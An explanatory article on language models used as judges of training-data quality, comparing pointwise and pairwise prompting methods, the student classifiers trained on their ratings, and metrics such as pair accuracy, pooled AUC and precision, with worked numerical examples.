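# Language models as judges of training-data quality: how well they separate clean from noisy examples on a stated criterion

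## What it means to have a language model judge training data

A large language model learns first from an enormous general collection of text, mostly web pages, and then from smaller sets of examples that show it how to behave. Some of this text is wrong or unwanted, and developers now often use another language model to find it. They write a prompt that names one property, such as factual accuracy, educational value or harmfulness, show the model a training example, and keep, drop or relabel the example based on the reply. A language model in this role is a *judge*, and the property is the *criterion*. An example is *noisy* if it has the defect the criterion is meant to detect, and *clean* if it doesn't.

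Clean and noisy are therefore relative terms. *Data Optimization for LLMs*, a survey by Wu (2026), finds no consensus definition of data quality, though nearly all earlier studies use the term to mean correctness or cleanness. *Surveying the Effects of Quality, Diversity, and Complexity in Synthetic Data*, by Havrilla, Dai and colleagues (2024), ties quality to a target task, so the same text can be good data for one purpose and noise for another. A judge that reads one example at a time cannot detect some of the defects Wu lists, such as duplication and imbalance between topics, because they are faults of a whole dataset.

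### Three kinds of training data

A language model trains first on pretraining documents, from which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Most of these documents come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web snapshots that goes back to 2007. Noise can mean gibberish, leftover menu text, a false statement or a good text on an unwanted subject. If the criterion is harmfulness, for example, an accurate, well-written guide to making a weapon is noisy. *propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) rates 18 properties of each document separately, including content safety, arguing that a single score conflates different qualities. A legal analysis, for instance, may be rich in reasoning but score low as teaching material. How much noise matters in pretraining is open to dispute. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that DCLM-Baseline, a standard filtered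 corpus, retains 2.1% of its original pool, but finds pretraining "surprisingly resilient" to looser filtering.

Instruction-response pairs come later and teach the model to do what a user asks. Alpaca, a well-known early set, has 52,002 of them, with responses written by an OpenAI model. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpaGasus*, found that many were incorrect or irrelevant. Where the response is a short answer, the noise is a wrong label. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) gives an example from SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems. Jake brings 6 balloons to the park and buys 3 more there, the question is how many he brought, and the official answer is 9 rather than 6. *KisMATH* (2025) took 1,000 problems from GSM8K, a standard collection of grade-school mathematics, and checked those where OpenAI's o3 model disagreed with the official answer. It found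 11 wrong answers and 9 ambiguous questions. These are minimum counts, because the check would have missed any error that o3 shared.

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Developers use these pairs to train a reward model, whose scores then guide the main model's training. The usual error is a swap, where the worse response is marked as chosen. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) represents label noise as swaps of this kind, and *PLC-DPO* (2026) adds noise by swapping the labels in up to 30% of pairs at random.

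Nobody knows the natural rate of swaps with much confidence. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab, a program that flags labels at odds with a trained model's predictions, on five public preference datasets. It flagged between 1.44% and 47.77% of the labels. If every flag in the top figure were a real mistake, that dataset's labels would be barely better than random, so the figure more likely includes both mistakes and pairs on which reasonable people differ. The second-highest figure, 39% for a human-labelled set called HH-RLHF, has some independent support. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, as more labels were flipped, reward models trained on HH-RLHF lost confidence faster than those trained on most other datasets, a possible sign that HH-RLHF was noisier to begin with.

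### From rules to prompted judges

Early filters used fixed rules. C4, a corpus made from a 2019 crawl, kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark and dropped any page with a curly bracket, which removed program code as well as junk. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) tested C4's rules one at a time and found that the punctuation rule helped most but deleted about 30% of all tokens. *CCNet* (Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues, 2019) filtered by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. It scored web pages with a small statistical model trained on Wikipedia, so a low perplexity meant, roughly, that a page read like Wikipedia. The paper reports that valid text from blog comments and specialist forums ended up in the worst third. Perplexity can also favour bad text, which is a worse mistake for anyone who cares about truth. Idahl and colleagues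 write that "fluent nonsense scores well". In 2020 OpenAI filtered the web data for GPT-3 with a classifier that used Wikipedia, books and pages linked to by Reddit users as its examples of good text, so it also favoured pages that resembled chosen sources. None of these tools could follow an instruction such as "keep the pages whose facts are right".

Developers began to use prompted models as judges at scale in 2023. In June Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, made the practice common for grading chatbot answers. GPT-4's verdicts matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. The same month Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Textbooks Are All You Need*, applied the idea to training data. They had GPT-4 rate about 100,000 code files for their educational value to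 a beginner, then trained a small classifier on those ratings to rate a collection of more than 35 million files. In July Chen and colleagues had ChatGPT score every Alpaca pair for accuracy from 0 to 5, and kept the 9,229 pairs that scored at least 4.5.

*How to Train Data-Efficient LLMs* (2024) tested whether prompted scores merely reproduce perplexity scores with more compute, and found no correlation between the two. With scoring models of the same size, selecting by prompted score also produced better training data than selecting by perplexity. By mid-2024, Penedo and colleagues had applied prompted scoring to 15 trillion tokens of web text, and most later pretraining filters of this type follow their procedure.

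### How judging data differs from grading answers

The method is the same in both jobs, but a judge of training data usually has no reference answer to check against. On a small set of mathematics questions, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, but in only 3 of 20 when the prompt included a reference solution. It made this mistake even on problems it could solve when asked separately, because the answers it was shown misled it. GPT-4 was a 2023 model, and by 2025 o3 was good enough to expose errors in GSM8K's answer key. The missing reference is still a problem, though, because web pages have no answer key and neither, as Havrilla and colleagues point out, does creative writing. Even when a training example comes with an official answer, the judge may be needed to check that answer.

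A chatbot benchmark may have 80 questions, but a pretraining corpus has billions of documents, which makes it far too expensive to run a large model on all of them. Penedo and colleagues had Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, score 460,000 web pages for educational value from 0 to 5. They then trained a *student classifier*, a small model that reproduces the judge's ratings, and ran it on the remaining pages, which took 6,000 hours of GPU time. *TBDFiltering* (2026) sends a document to the large model only when an estimate that takes less compute is unreliable. In both methods, the judge scores a small fraction of the data, and its mistakes spread to documents it did not score.

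If a language model misgrades a chatbot's answer, someone can correct the score later, but if it misjudges a training example, the mistake changes what the next model is trained on. Systematic errors change the make-up of the whole corpus. The educational filter of Penedo and colleagues left a corpus with much more text on teaching and history and less on business, entertainment and travel, although nobody had instructed the judge to remove travel writing.

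### A word problem with one wrong step

A small example shows the role of the criterion. A school buys 6 boxes of 24 pencils and gives 15 pencils to each of its 8 classes. How many pencils are left? Here is a correct worked solution beside a copy with one wrong step.

| Step | Clean solution | Noisy solution |
|---|---|---|
| Pencils bought | 6 × 24 = 144 | 6 × 24 = 154 |
| Pencils given out | 8 × 15 = 120 | 8 × 15 = 120 |
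| Pencils left | 144 − 120 = 24 | 154 − 120 = 34 |

Only the first line of the noisy copy contains an error; the last line subtracts correctly from the wrong number. This is a *planted defect*, an error added on purpose, so the right verdict is known in advance. A rule about punctuation would pass both copies, and a model trained on Wikipedia prose would probably score 154 and 144 about the same.

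A general quality question is not much better at isolating the fault. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) uses a typical prompt, in which the judge rates a response from 1 to 10, considering its helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The two pencil solutions are equally relevant, deep, creative and detailed. A judge weighing all six qualities could reasonably give the clean one an 8 and the noisy one a 7, or even give both an 8.

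When a language model judges an example on a specific criterion, the example's other qualities should not affect the judgment. The prompt in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) tells the judge to apply the rubric it receives strictly, "not evaluating in general". The prompt in *StepWiser* (2025) is narrower and has the judge decide whether a chunk of reasoning contains any explicit errors. A chunk that states "6 × 24 = 154" contains one, because the product is 144, even if the work is tidily laid out.

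Even the question "is it correct?" needs some care. Suppose the noisy copy had a second slip, 8 × 15 = 130. Then the two errors would give the right answer, 154 − 130 = 24, and a check of the final answer alone would pass the solution. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) therefore prompts the judge to mark flawed reasoning as flawed even when the final answer is right, and the manual for human annotators in *MR-GSM8K* (2023) contains much the same warning.

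The correct verdict may change with the criterion. *QuRating* (2024) describes educational value partly in terms of clear explanations and step-by-step reasoning, and both copies have those. A maths teacher would object to the second copy, but a judge that rated the two equally would be following its instructions as written. Both copies are clean if the criterion is harmfulness.

### Ratings, errors and agreement

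Judges give verdicts in two basic forms. In a *pointwise rating*, the judge scores one example on its own, say 9 out of 10 for the clean pencil solution and 4 for the noisy one. In a *pairwise comparison*, the judge sees both and picks the one that better meets the criterion. *Pair accuracy* is the share of clean/noisy pairs in which the judge prefers the clean example. A judge that does so in 45 of 50 pairs scores 90%, and guessing would give about 50%. To turn pointwise ratings into a filter, a developer also needs a *threshold*, the score at or below which the developer removes examples. A threshold of 5 would remove the noisy pencil solution and keep the clean one.

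Now take 100 worked solutions, 10 of them noisy, and a judge that flags 17.

| | Noisy | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 81 | 83 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The *base rate*, the share of examples that are noisy before any filtering, is 10%. The *true positive rate*, which many papers call recall, is the share of noisy examples that the judge flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The *false positive rate* is the share of clean examples that it flags, here 9 of 90, or 10%. *Precision* is the share of flagged examples that are noisy, here 8 of 17, or 47%, so this judge throws away slightly more good solutions than bad ones. *F1* combines precision *P* and true positive rate *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). It is 0.59 here, and it is high only when both *P* and *R* are high.

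An F1 score means little unless the reader knows which class counts as positive and where the true labels came from. Penedo and colleagues report an F1 of 82% for their student classifier, with pages worth keeping as the positive class and Llama-3-70B's ratings as the true labels. The score therefore measures how well the student reproduced those ratings, not whether the ratings were correct.

*Cohen's kappa* measures agreement between two sets of labels after allowing for chance. In the table, the judge's verdict matches the true label 89 times in 100, but random flagging at the same rate would match about 76 times. Kappa is the judge's improvement over chance divided by the largest possible improvement, (89 − 76.4)/(100 − 76.4), or 0.53. A judge that never flagged anything would match 90 times in 100 but have a kappa of zero. For graded scores, Idahl and colleagues use a weighted version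 of kappa. With quadratic weights, a disagreement of two points counts four times as much as a disagreement of one.

*Rank correlation* measures how closely two orderings agree, from −1 when one is the reverse of the other to 1 when they are identical. If a judge and a teacher rank five solutions and differ only in the order of two neighbours, Spearman's correlation, the usual version, is 0.9. Because only the order counts, a judge that rates every solution two points too high still has a rank correlation of 1 with the teacher, but at a threshold of 5 it would accept noisy solutions that deserved a 4.

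## How the judges are prompted and run

Most pretraining filters pair a judge with a student classifier. They differ most in the judge's prompt, which sets the judge's criterion and the format of its answer. The answer may be a single number, the letter A or B, or a form with 18 fields.

### A score built up point by point

For FineWeb-Edu, the educational part of their web corpus, Penedo and colleagues prompted a language model to rate how useful a web page would be for teaching schoolchildren. The prompt lists five conditions worth one point each.

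| Point | Condition, in brief |
|---|---|
| 1 | Some basic information on an educational topic, even among advertisements |
| 2 | Some educational elements, but superficial, disorganised or far from school standards |
| 3 | Suitable for teaching, coherent, and introduces key ideas from school curricula |
| 4 | Like a textbook chapter, clearly written, focused and not too advanced |
| 5 | Outstanding for teaching children, with detailed reasoning and nothing off-topic or complex |

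The judge, Llama-3-70B, then justifies its total in up to 100 words and ends with the score. Penedo and colleagues tried several formats, and this additive one, taken from earlier work, did best. They kept the level to school age to keep the judge from favouring highly technical pages, such as research abstracts.

The judge has to treat the five conditions as steps on a scale and choose the one that fits the page, because they don't really work as separate tests. The second point, for example, goes to pages that do *not* align closely with educational standards, so a good textbook chapter would miss it if the judge read the condition literally. Each step also combines topic, coherence, style and reading level, so a score of 2 could mean a superficial article or a muddled one. None of the conditions covers whether the page is correct.

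The student classifier uses an existing embedding model to turn a page into a list of numbers that represents its content, and a linear regression to turn those numbers into a score. Penedo and colleagues trained only the regression, on 410,000 of the judge's ratings, and used the other 50,000 to pick the best version. They rounded its predictions to whole numbers and kept every page that scored 3 or more, which left 1.3 trillion of the original 15 trillion tokens, or about 9%.

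They chose that threshold by filtering the corpus at several cutoffs and training a 1.71-billion-parameter model on 28 billion tokens from each version. A cutoff of 3 gave the best average score on their benchmarks. In a longer run on 350 billion tokens, the filter raised the model's score from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. These gains are large, although one would expect teaching material to help most on exam questions. The results support the pipeline as a whole, but they don't measure how many pages the judge misrated.

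### Choosing the better of two texts

*QuRating*, published in 2024, uses comparisons instead of scores. Its prompt shows the judge two excerpts and asks which one better meets a single criterion. There are four criteria, each with its own version of the prompt:

- **Writing style:** which text is more "polished and beautiful".
- **Facts and trivia:** which text contains more facts, with obscure ones preferred to common knowledge.
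- **Educational value:** which text teaches more, for example by including questions and answers.
- **Required expertise:** which text takes more prior knowledge to understand.

The second criterion is the number of facts in a text. The prompt has no instruction to check whether they are true, so a page of invented trivia could score well.

The rest of the prompt tells the judge to ignore the texts' language, length and order, to choose even when the two are similar, and to answer with a single word. Despite these instructions, the judge, the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5-turbo, still favoured texts by position, and the final ratings still leaned towards English. To offset the position bias, the researchers showed it every pair in both orders, drew 20 answers each time, and averaged them into a confidence between 0 and 1. A judge that always picks the first text then gets a confidence of 0.5,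 which counts as no preference. The researchers also cut the excerpts to at most 512 tokens, because with longer ones the judge often chose by position alone.

They collected judgments on 250,000 pairs for each criterion. This cost $2,820 in total, or about 0.3 cents per pair for each criterion. GPT-4 would have been too expensive at that scale.

### Turning comparisons into scores

A comparison shows which of two documents is better, but a filter needs a score for each document. The usual way to get one is the *Bradley-Terry model*, a statistical method from 1952. If documents A and B have scores *a* and *b*, the model puts the probability that the judge prefers B at

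*P*(B beats A) = 1 / (1 + e^(*a* − *b*)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. To fit the model, a developer finds the scores that make the judge's verdicts most probable. Suppose a judge prefers the clean pencil solution to the noisy one 88% of the time, and the noisy one to a page of spam 73% of the time. Scores of 3, 1 and 0 fit both results. They also predict that the judge would prefer the clean solution to the spam 95% of the time, though it has never compared the two.

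Only the differences between Bradley-Terry scores matter, so adding 10 to all three would change nothing. If every document in a pool is noisy, the least noisy ones still get the highest scores, and no score marks the point where documents become acceptable. Developers who use these scores usually keep a fixed share of the pool.

*QuRating* trains a student classifier to turn the judge's pairwise comparisons into scores. The 250,000 pairs came from 500,000 documents, so each document appeared in about one pair, far too few to score it reliably from the comparisons alone. The student, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, reads a single text and outputs a score for each criterion. Training adjusts the student until the differences between its scores match the judge's confidences. The trained student can rate any document on its own, and it rated 260 billion tokens in the equivalent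 of 520 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip.

The student agreed with the judge on more than 93% of pairs held back from training, counting only pairs where the judge had chosen the same text at least 75% of the time. Depending on the criterion, this threshold excluded between a quarter and a third of all pairs, except for writing style on program code, where it excluded nearly three quarters. The excluded pairs include the close calls, which a filter also has to rank.

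The researchers then trained new models, also with 1.3 billion parameters, on 30 billion tokens chosen by each criterion. Higher-rated documents were more likely to be selected, but lower-rated ones could still be included. Selecting by educational value gave an average of 46.7% on ten benchmarks, compared with 44.9% for random selection and 46.8% for random selection with 50% more data. Keeping only the top-rated documents gave the same average but did worse than random selection on some tasks.

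Selecting for writing style, by contrast, gave 45.0%, almost no gain. Poor judging doesn't obviously explain this, since the judge had agreed with the researchers about style on 97.6% of clear-cut pairs. A judge can apply a criterion well and still select data that does little for the model trained on it, because the criterion may be a poor guide to useful data.

### Many criteria in one prompt

In *DataMan*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) wanted a longer list of criteria that relied less on human intuition. They took the documents with the highest and lowest 2% of perplexity scores and had GPT-4 explain why each was hard or easy to predict. After several rounds of refinement, they had 13 criteria, including accuracy, coherence, originality and sensitivity, plus an overall score. The judge, also GPT-4, rates a document from 1 to 5 on each one and assigns it to one of 15 subject areas.

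Labelling 35,700 documents this way cost $13,858, or about 39 cents each. The 1.5-billion-parameter student gave the same label as GPT-4 about 80% of the time. This figure is not comparable with the 93% in *QuRating*. Random guessing would score about 20% on a five-point scale and 50% on a choice between two texts, and Peng and colleagues could not restrict their test to pairs on which the judge was confident. In retraining tests with 1.3-billion-parameter models, their selections beat the best *QuRating* selection by 0.4 to 4.3 percentage points.

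The prompt behind propella-1, released in February 2026, is far longer. Idahl and colleagues wrote a rubric of about 8,000 words, with the permitted values for each of 18 properties, good and bad examples, and guidance on choosing between neighbouring values. With its instructions, the prompt is about 14,000 tokens, longer than many of the documents being judged. The model returns a structured record, so a developer can later select documents by any combination of properties, such as deep reasoning, little advertising and no personal information.

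Several frontier models labelled the training sample with the full rubric. The students, small language models with up to 4 billion parameters, learned the rubric from those labels and need a prompt of only 800 tokens. Other models did worse when given the short prompt. The short prompt saves a lot of computation, but a student still needs much more than a linear regression does. At the speed Idahl and colleagues report, their 4-billion-parameter model would need roughly 80,000 H100 hours to process 15 trillion tokens, compared with the 6,000 hours that Penedo and colleagues used.

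Providers of commercial judges may also block the documents that matter most to a safety filter. Idahl and colleagues found that some providers' content filters blocked problematic documents, so they labelled a small number by hand. *QuRating* also attributes the loss of more than 4,000 of its 250,000 pairs to content filters. A loss of under 2% hardly matters for a criterion such as educational value, but for harmfulness the missing documents could include many of the clearest examples of noise.

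Despite its length, the propella-1 rubric has no property for factual accuracy, but a newer prompt from an Nvidia project includes it. *Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, to rate documents from 1 to 5 on writing style, expertise, educational value, "Fact Density / Accuracy" and efficiency. The judge reasons first, then explains each score in a sentence or two, and finally gives an overall score without using a fixed formula.

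Under the accuracy heading, the prompt requires all claims to be correct and also rewards a high number of specific facts. These two criteria can conflict. A page with 50 facts, one of them false, is dense but not fully accurate, and the prompt gives no rule for scoring it.

One published example shows how such a rubric can go wrong. The document is a worked solution to an algebra problem with a missing denominator. It contains guesses at the fraction, different answers for different denominators, and a closing request for clarification. The judge gave it 5 for educational value, 5 for facts and accuracy, and 4 overall. The accuracy score is defensible because each algebraic step is right, but the problem is incomplete, and none of the rubric's five headings covers completeness.

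Cui and colleagues keep low-scoring documents in the data. During training they put a label, from "low" to "high", in front of each document, and they later prompt the finished model with a label or description for good text. A misjudged document therefore stays in the data with the wrong label. A 7.5-billion-parameter model trained from scratch this way averaged 48.7% on their benchmarks, compared with 43.1% for one trained without labels. They caution that scores may mean different things in different subject areas, and that expertise and fact density may overlap. They also suspect that the judge gave high scores to conventional boilerplate in program code.

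### Pointwise or pairwise

*QuRating* bases its case for comparisons partly on a small experiment. The researchers ranked ten texts by writing style, from the opening of a Fitzgerald novel down to a string of random characters. GPT-3.5-turbo then either scored each text from 1 to 10 or compared every pair. Agreement with the researchers' ranking was 0.79 for comparisons and 0.61 for scores, measured by Kendall's tau, a rank correlation based on how many pairs two rankings put in the same order. If there were no ties, the judge ordered about 40 of the 45 pairs correctly by comparing and about 36 by scoring. This is weak evidence about judges in general because it covers one criterion, ten texts and one model from 2023.

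A later test used a stronger model and more texts. *MuRating* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) translated 200 pairs of English texts into Arabic and another 200 into Spanish. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, rated the originals and the translations 20 times each by two methods, comparing the texts in a pair and scoring single texts from 1 to 10. It was prompted to judge content and disregard language, so a text and its translation should have received the same rating. The comparisons were nearly the same across languages. The scores often differed, mostly for texts in the range from 3 to 6, but were stable for very good and very bad texts. A developer is likely to put a threshold in the middle of the scale, where the scores were less stable. The test measures only consistency, so a judge that made the same errors in every language would pass it.

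Comparisons also make it easy to combine judges that use different scales. Chen and colleagues counted the preferences of four existing English raters, including GPT-4o and the FineWeb-Edu student, as votes between two texts, so three votes to one became a preference of 75%. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model to 300,000 pairs, then translated pairs into 17 languages and kept the same preferences. For another 75,000 pairs, each one text in two languages, they set the preference at 50%, which teaches their student to ignore which language a text is in.

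Prompted judges don't always beat older kinds of filter. In English, a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained on the combined selection averaged 51.2% on 12 benchmarks, against 50.2% for the best single rater, the DCLM classifier. That classifier learns from examples of good and ordinary text and uses no prompted judge. The FineWeb-Edu student came next with 49.5%. The *QuRating* student reached 48.3%, slightly below random selection with 50% more data.

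Peng and colleagues argue for scores over pairwise comparisons, first because small differences often don't matter. Even people struggle to rank the three best texts in the *QuRating* experiment (a novel, a paper on gene editing and a featured Wikipedia article), and a developer would want to keep all three. The argument is good when the criterion has a natural pass mark. If the question is whether a worked solution contains an error, two correct solutions should both pass, and forcing the judge to choose between them adds no useful information.

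Peng and colleagues' second argument against pairwise comparison is its cost, which they overstate. They count *N*(*N* − 1) comparisons for *N* documents, each with 40 answers from the judge, but there is no need to compare every document with every other. *QuRating* used half as many pairs as documents, and its judgments cost about a fifth as much as theirs in total. These totals don't show which format is cheaper, because *QuRating* used shorter excerpts and GPT-3.5-turbo, a much cheaper model than the GPT-4 that Peng and colleagues used.

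They also found that their own overall scores ranged from 3 to 5 for documents in the middle of the *QuRating* rankings, and they read this as a sign that pointwise rating detects differences that pairwise rating misses. But inconsistent scoring would produce the same spread, and nobody had independent labels for those documents. Finally, they cite a mathematical result under which the error in a student's ranking shrinks as its predictions get closer to its training labels. Those labels are GPT-4's scores, so the result only shows that the student's ranking gets closer to GPT-4's, whether or not those scores are correct.

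Cui and colleagues score most data pointwise, but switch to pairwise comparisons for small, carefully selected sets in which nearly every document gets a similar score. They put each document in seven randomly ordered pairs, fit a Bradley-Terry model and divide the results into five levels. This seems sensible, because pointwise rating is simpler and can reject both documents in a pair, while comparisons help when the scores are too similar and the developer still needs a ranking.

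### Criteria written by a model

People wrote or edited the criteria in all of these prompts. In *Rule-based Data Selection for Large Language Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2024) instead described the data and the task to GPT-4 and had it write 50 rules. Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model, then scored 10,000 documents on every rule, from 0 to 1. Many of the rules were near-copies of one another, so the researchers then picked ten that overlapped as little as possible.

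Each rule has a list of 10,000 scores, and two rules overlap if their lists point in similar directions. Li and colleagues chose among the rules with a *determinantal point process*, a random procedure that favours varied sets. The chance of drawing a set is proportional to the determinant of a table of the overlaps between its members. For two rules with score lists scaled to length 1 and an overlap of *c*, the determinant is 1 − *c*². The determinant is 0.19 for an overlap of 0.9 and 0.91 for an overlap of 0.3, so the more varied pair is almost five times as likely to be drawn.

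However, a rule with low overlap is not necessarily a good one. If the judge cannot apply a rule and scores examples on it more or less at random, those scores will have little in common with the scores for other rules, so the procedure will tend to favour that rule. The method removes repetition among the rules but relies on GPT-4 having written useful ones.

Each document's scores on the ten chosen rules are then averaged into one, which loses much of the detail that separate rules provide. Selection also favors high-scoring documents only weakly. A document's chance of selection is proportional to e raised to the power of its score, and scores run from 0 to 1, so a document scoring 1 is at most about 2.7 times as likely to be picked as one scoring 0.

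This may help explain why the gains in general training were small. After further training on 20,000 selected documents, a 1-billion-parameter model averaged 43.2% on five benchmarks, against 42.8% with the four *QuRating* criteria and 42.6% before the extra training. The method did better in specialised areas. On programming tasks, Llama-3-8B reached 48.6%, compared with 45.9% when the judge rated the data without rules. The main attraction of this design is that a developer can get a new set of rules for a particular task, such as medicine or code, with a single request to GPT-4.

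### What the developers compared the ratings with

The table sets out what each judge returned and what its developers used as a standard.

| Source | Judge | What the judge returned | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penedo and colleagues | Llama-3-70B | One score from 0 to 5 | Benchmarks after retraining |
| *QuRating* | GPT-3.5-turbo | A choice between two texts on each of 4 criteria | The researchers' own preferences; retraining |
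| Peng and colleagues | GPT-4 | 14 scores from 1 to 5 and a subject | Five people's ratings of 20 documents; retraining |
| Idahl and colleagues | Several frontier models | 18 properties | Gemini-3-Pro's labels on 3,000 documents |
| Li and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Scores from 0 to 1 on 10 chosen rules | GPT-4's comparisons of 100 documents; retraining |
| Cui and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 5 scores, an overall score and a critique | Benchmarks after retraining |

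Two of these standards are other language models. The largest propella-1 model has an overall agreement of 0.779 with Gemini-3-Pro, a frontier model from Google. This figure is a weighted average of three measures, mostly the weighted kappa used for graded scores, so it does not mean 77.9% accuracy. It is calculated with Gemini's answers taken as correct. Idahl and colleagues acknowledge that their models and Gemini may share the same mistakes, which would raise the agreement. They had not compared the labels with human ones or tested whether filtering with them improves a trained model.

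Li and colleagues treat GPT-4's verdicts as the "ground truth". They had it compare 50 web pages with one another, and separately 50 film reviews, in both orders, and discarded any pair for which the verdict changed with the order. This left only about 1,000 of 2,450 comparisons for the web pages, and the ground-truth scores are based on those. The finding that less repetitive rules give more accurate ratings therefore means, strictly, that such rules bring Llama-3-8B's ratings closer to GPT-4's.

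The human checks are more informative, but they used easy cases. For educational value, the *QuRating* researchers paired Khan Academy lessons and textbook chapters with reality-television transcripts and gossip columns. The judge agreed with them on 98.2% of these pairs, and on 91.9% of the pairs for facts and trivia. In ordinary web text, where the contrasts are less stark, the researchers noticed that some highly rated pages were about schools and universities but taught nothing. They suggested that a better prompt or a stronger judge might fix this.

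Peng and colleagues had five people rate 20 documents on all 14 criteria, and GPT-4 matched the majority more than 95% of the time. They had chosen ten good documents and ten bad ones, deliberately leaving a gap in quality between the two groups. A judge that assessed only overall quality could do well on most of the criteria, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4 can distinguish between criteria such as accuracy and coherence.

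A student adds its own errors to the judge's. Suppose a judge picks the cleaner text in 90% of pairs, and its student copies 93% of the judge's choices. If the two kinds of error are independent, the student copies a correct choice in 83.7% of pairs and reverses a wrong one in 0.7%, so it is right about 84% of the time. A developer can't calculate this from the 93% alone, because it also depends on the judge's accuracy, which must be measured on pairs whose correct order is already known.

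## What accuracy on labelled pairs does and does not imply

Researchers can easily make labelled pairs by planting defects in copies of clean documents. A judge that rates the damaged copy as worse in 92% of these pairs may still be a poor filter for a real corpus, where it has no clean copy to compare each document with and the same score threshold applies to a tax guide and a geometry proof.

A damaged copy and its original have the same topic, difficulty and style. If the judge gives proofs unduly high noisiness scores, it does so for both members of a pair, so the bias cancels when a researcher compares them, but not when a researcher compares a proof with a tax guide. *Pooled AUC* is affected by such biases because it compares examples from across the dataset. It is the probability that a random noisy example gets a higher noisiness score than a random clean one, with a tie counting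 as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUC stands for "area under the curve", because this probability equals the area under a plot of the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves.

### One judge with two very different results

Suppose a judge gives every example a noisiness score, which is the sum of three parts:

- an *item effect*, the judge's general suspicion of this kind of text, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1
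- rating noise, which differs each time the judge rates a text, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5
- a defect effect, which adds 1 if the example is noisy and 0 if it is clean.

Assume that the first two parts follow normal distributions (bell curves) and are independent of each other and of the defect.

The item effect cancels within a matched pair. The noisy copy scores 1 point higher on average, and rating noise gives the difference between the two scores a standard deviation of √(0.25 + 0.25), or 0.71. The judge gets the pair right when the difference is above zero. The average difference is 1/0.71 = 1.41 standard deviations above zero, so pair accuracy is 92%.

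The average difference between a noisy example and a clean one on another subject is still 1, but two item effects now add to its spread, raising the standard deviation to √(1 + 0.25 + 1 + 0.25), or 1.58. The average is only 0.63 standard deviations above zero, so pooled AUC is 0.74.

A developer who wants to lose no more than 5% of the clean examples has to set the threshold at 1.84 or higher, because clean scores average 0 with a standard deviation of √1.25, or 1.12, and 1.645 × 1.12 = 1.84. Noisy scores have the same standard deviation but average 1, so a threshold of 1.84 is 0.84 points, or 0.75 standard deviations, above their average. Only 23% of noisy examples score that high. To catch 90% of them, the developer would have to discard 65% of the clean examples.

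Averaging enough repeated ratings to remove the rating noise entirely would raise pair accuracy to 100%, but it would raise pooled AUC only to 0.76 and the true positive rate only to 26%. A separate threshold for each topic would help more, raising the true positive rate to 31% if topic accounted for half of the variance in the item effect.

These results depend on every defect shifting the score by the same amount. Suppose instead that 84% of the defects are so blatant that the judge always catches them, and that the other 16% have no effect on its score. The judge gets all the blatant pairs right and half of the others, so its pair accuracy is again 92%. But at the same false positive rate of 5%, its true positive rate is 85%. A developer can't tell from pair accuracy alone which of these two judges they have.

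### Evidence on item effects

Item effects of this size occur in practice. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, scored responses to 5,000 chatbot prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in its scores, and differences between responses to the same prompt accounted for the other 26%. By comparison, differences between items would account for about 67% of the variance in a test set of matched pairs in the worked example.

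The item effect is not necessarily a mistake, though. The reference scores in Landesberg's data also varied mostly between prompts (81%), and GPT-5's scores partly matched them on which prompts had poor responses. Its correlation with the reference was 0.47 over the whole dataset but 0.27 within prompts, so pooling made the agreement look stronger here. *Poolwise* (2026), which tests reward models on selection across prompts, likewise treats prompt-level quality as part of the criterion on one of its datasets, where 26% of the variation in ratings is between prompts.

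Whether the item effect hurts a filter therefore depends on where the noise is. If false statements are spread evenly across subjects, giving some subjects lower scores only adds error. But when they cluster on, say, pages that sell supplements, giving those pages lower scores catches more false statements, but also rejects more of the accurate pages on the same subject. Planted defects usually go into examples regardless of topic, so a test built from them can't show this benefit.

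A side-by-side test can also overstate how well the same judge will do in a filter that scores one document at a time. When GPT-5 scored responses individually, it used only about 20 different scores, and 66.5% of comparisons between similar responses ended in a tie. It agreed with the reference on the better response 67.6% of the time where neither had a tie, and 55.2% with ties counted as half. Landesberg then gave the same model 7,000 pairs side by side, and its accuracy with ties counted as half rose from 60.5% to 80.6%.

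### Base rates and precision

The base rate doesn't affect pair accuracy, because the researcher builds each test pair from one clean and one noisy example, but it has a large effect on precision. The table shows the results of applying the judge from the worked example, which has a 5% false positive rate, to 10,000 documents.

| | 10% noisy | 1% noisy |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy documents | 1,000 | 100 |
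| Noisy documents flagged | 226 | 23 |
| Clean documents flagged | 450 | 495 |
| Precision | 33% | 4% |
| Noisy share of the documents kept | 8.3% | 0.8% |

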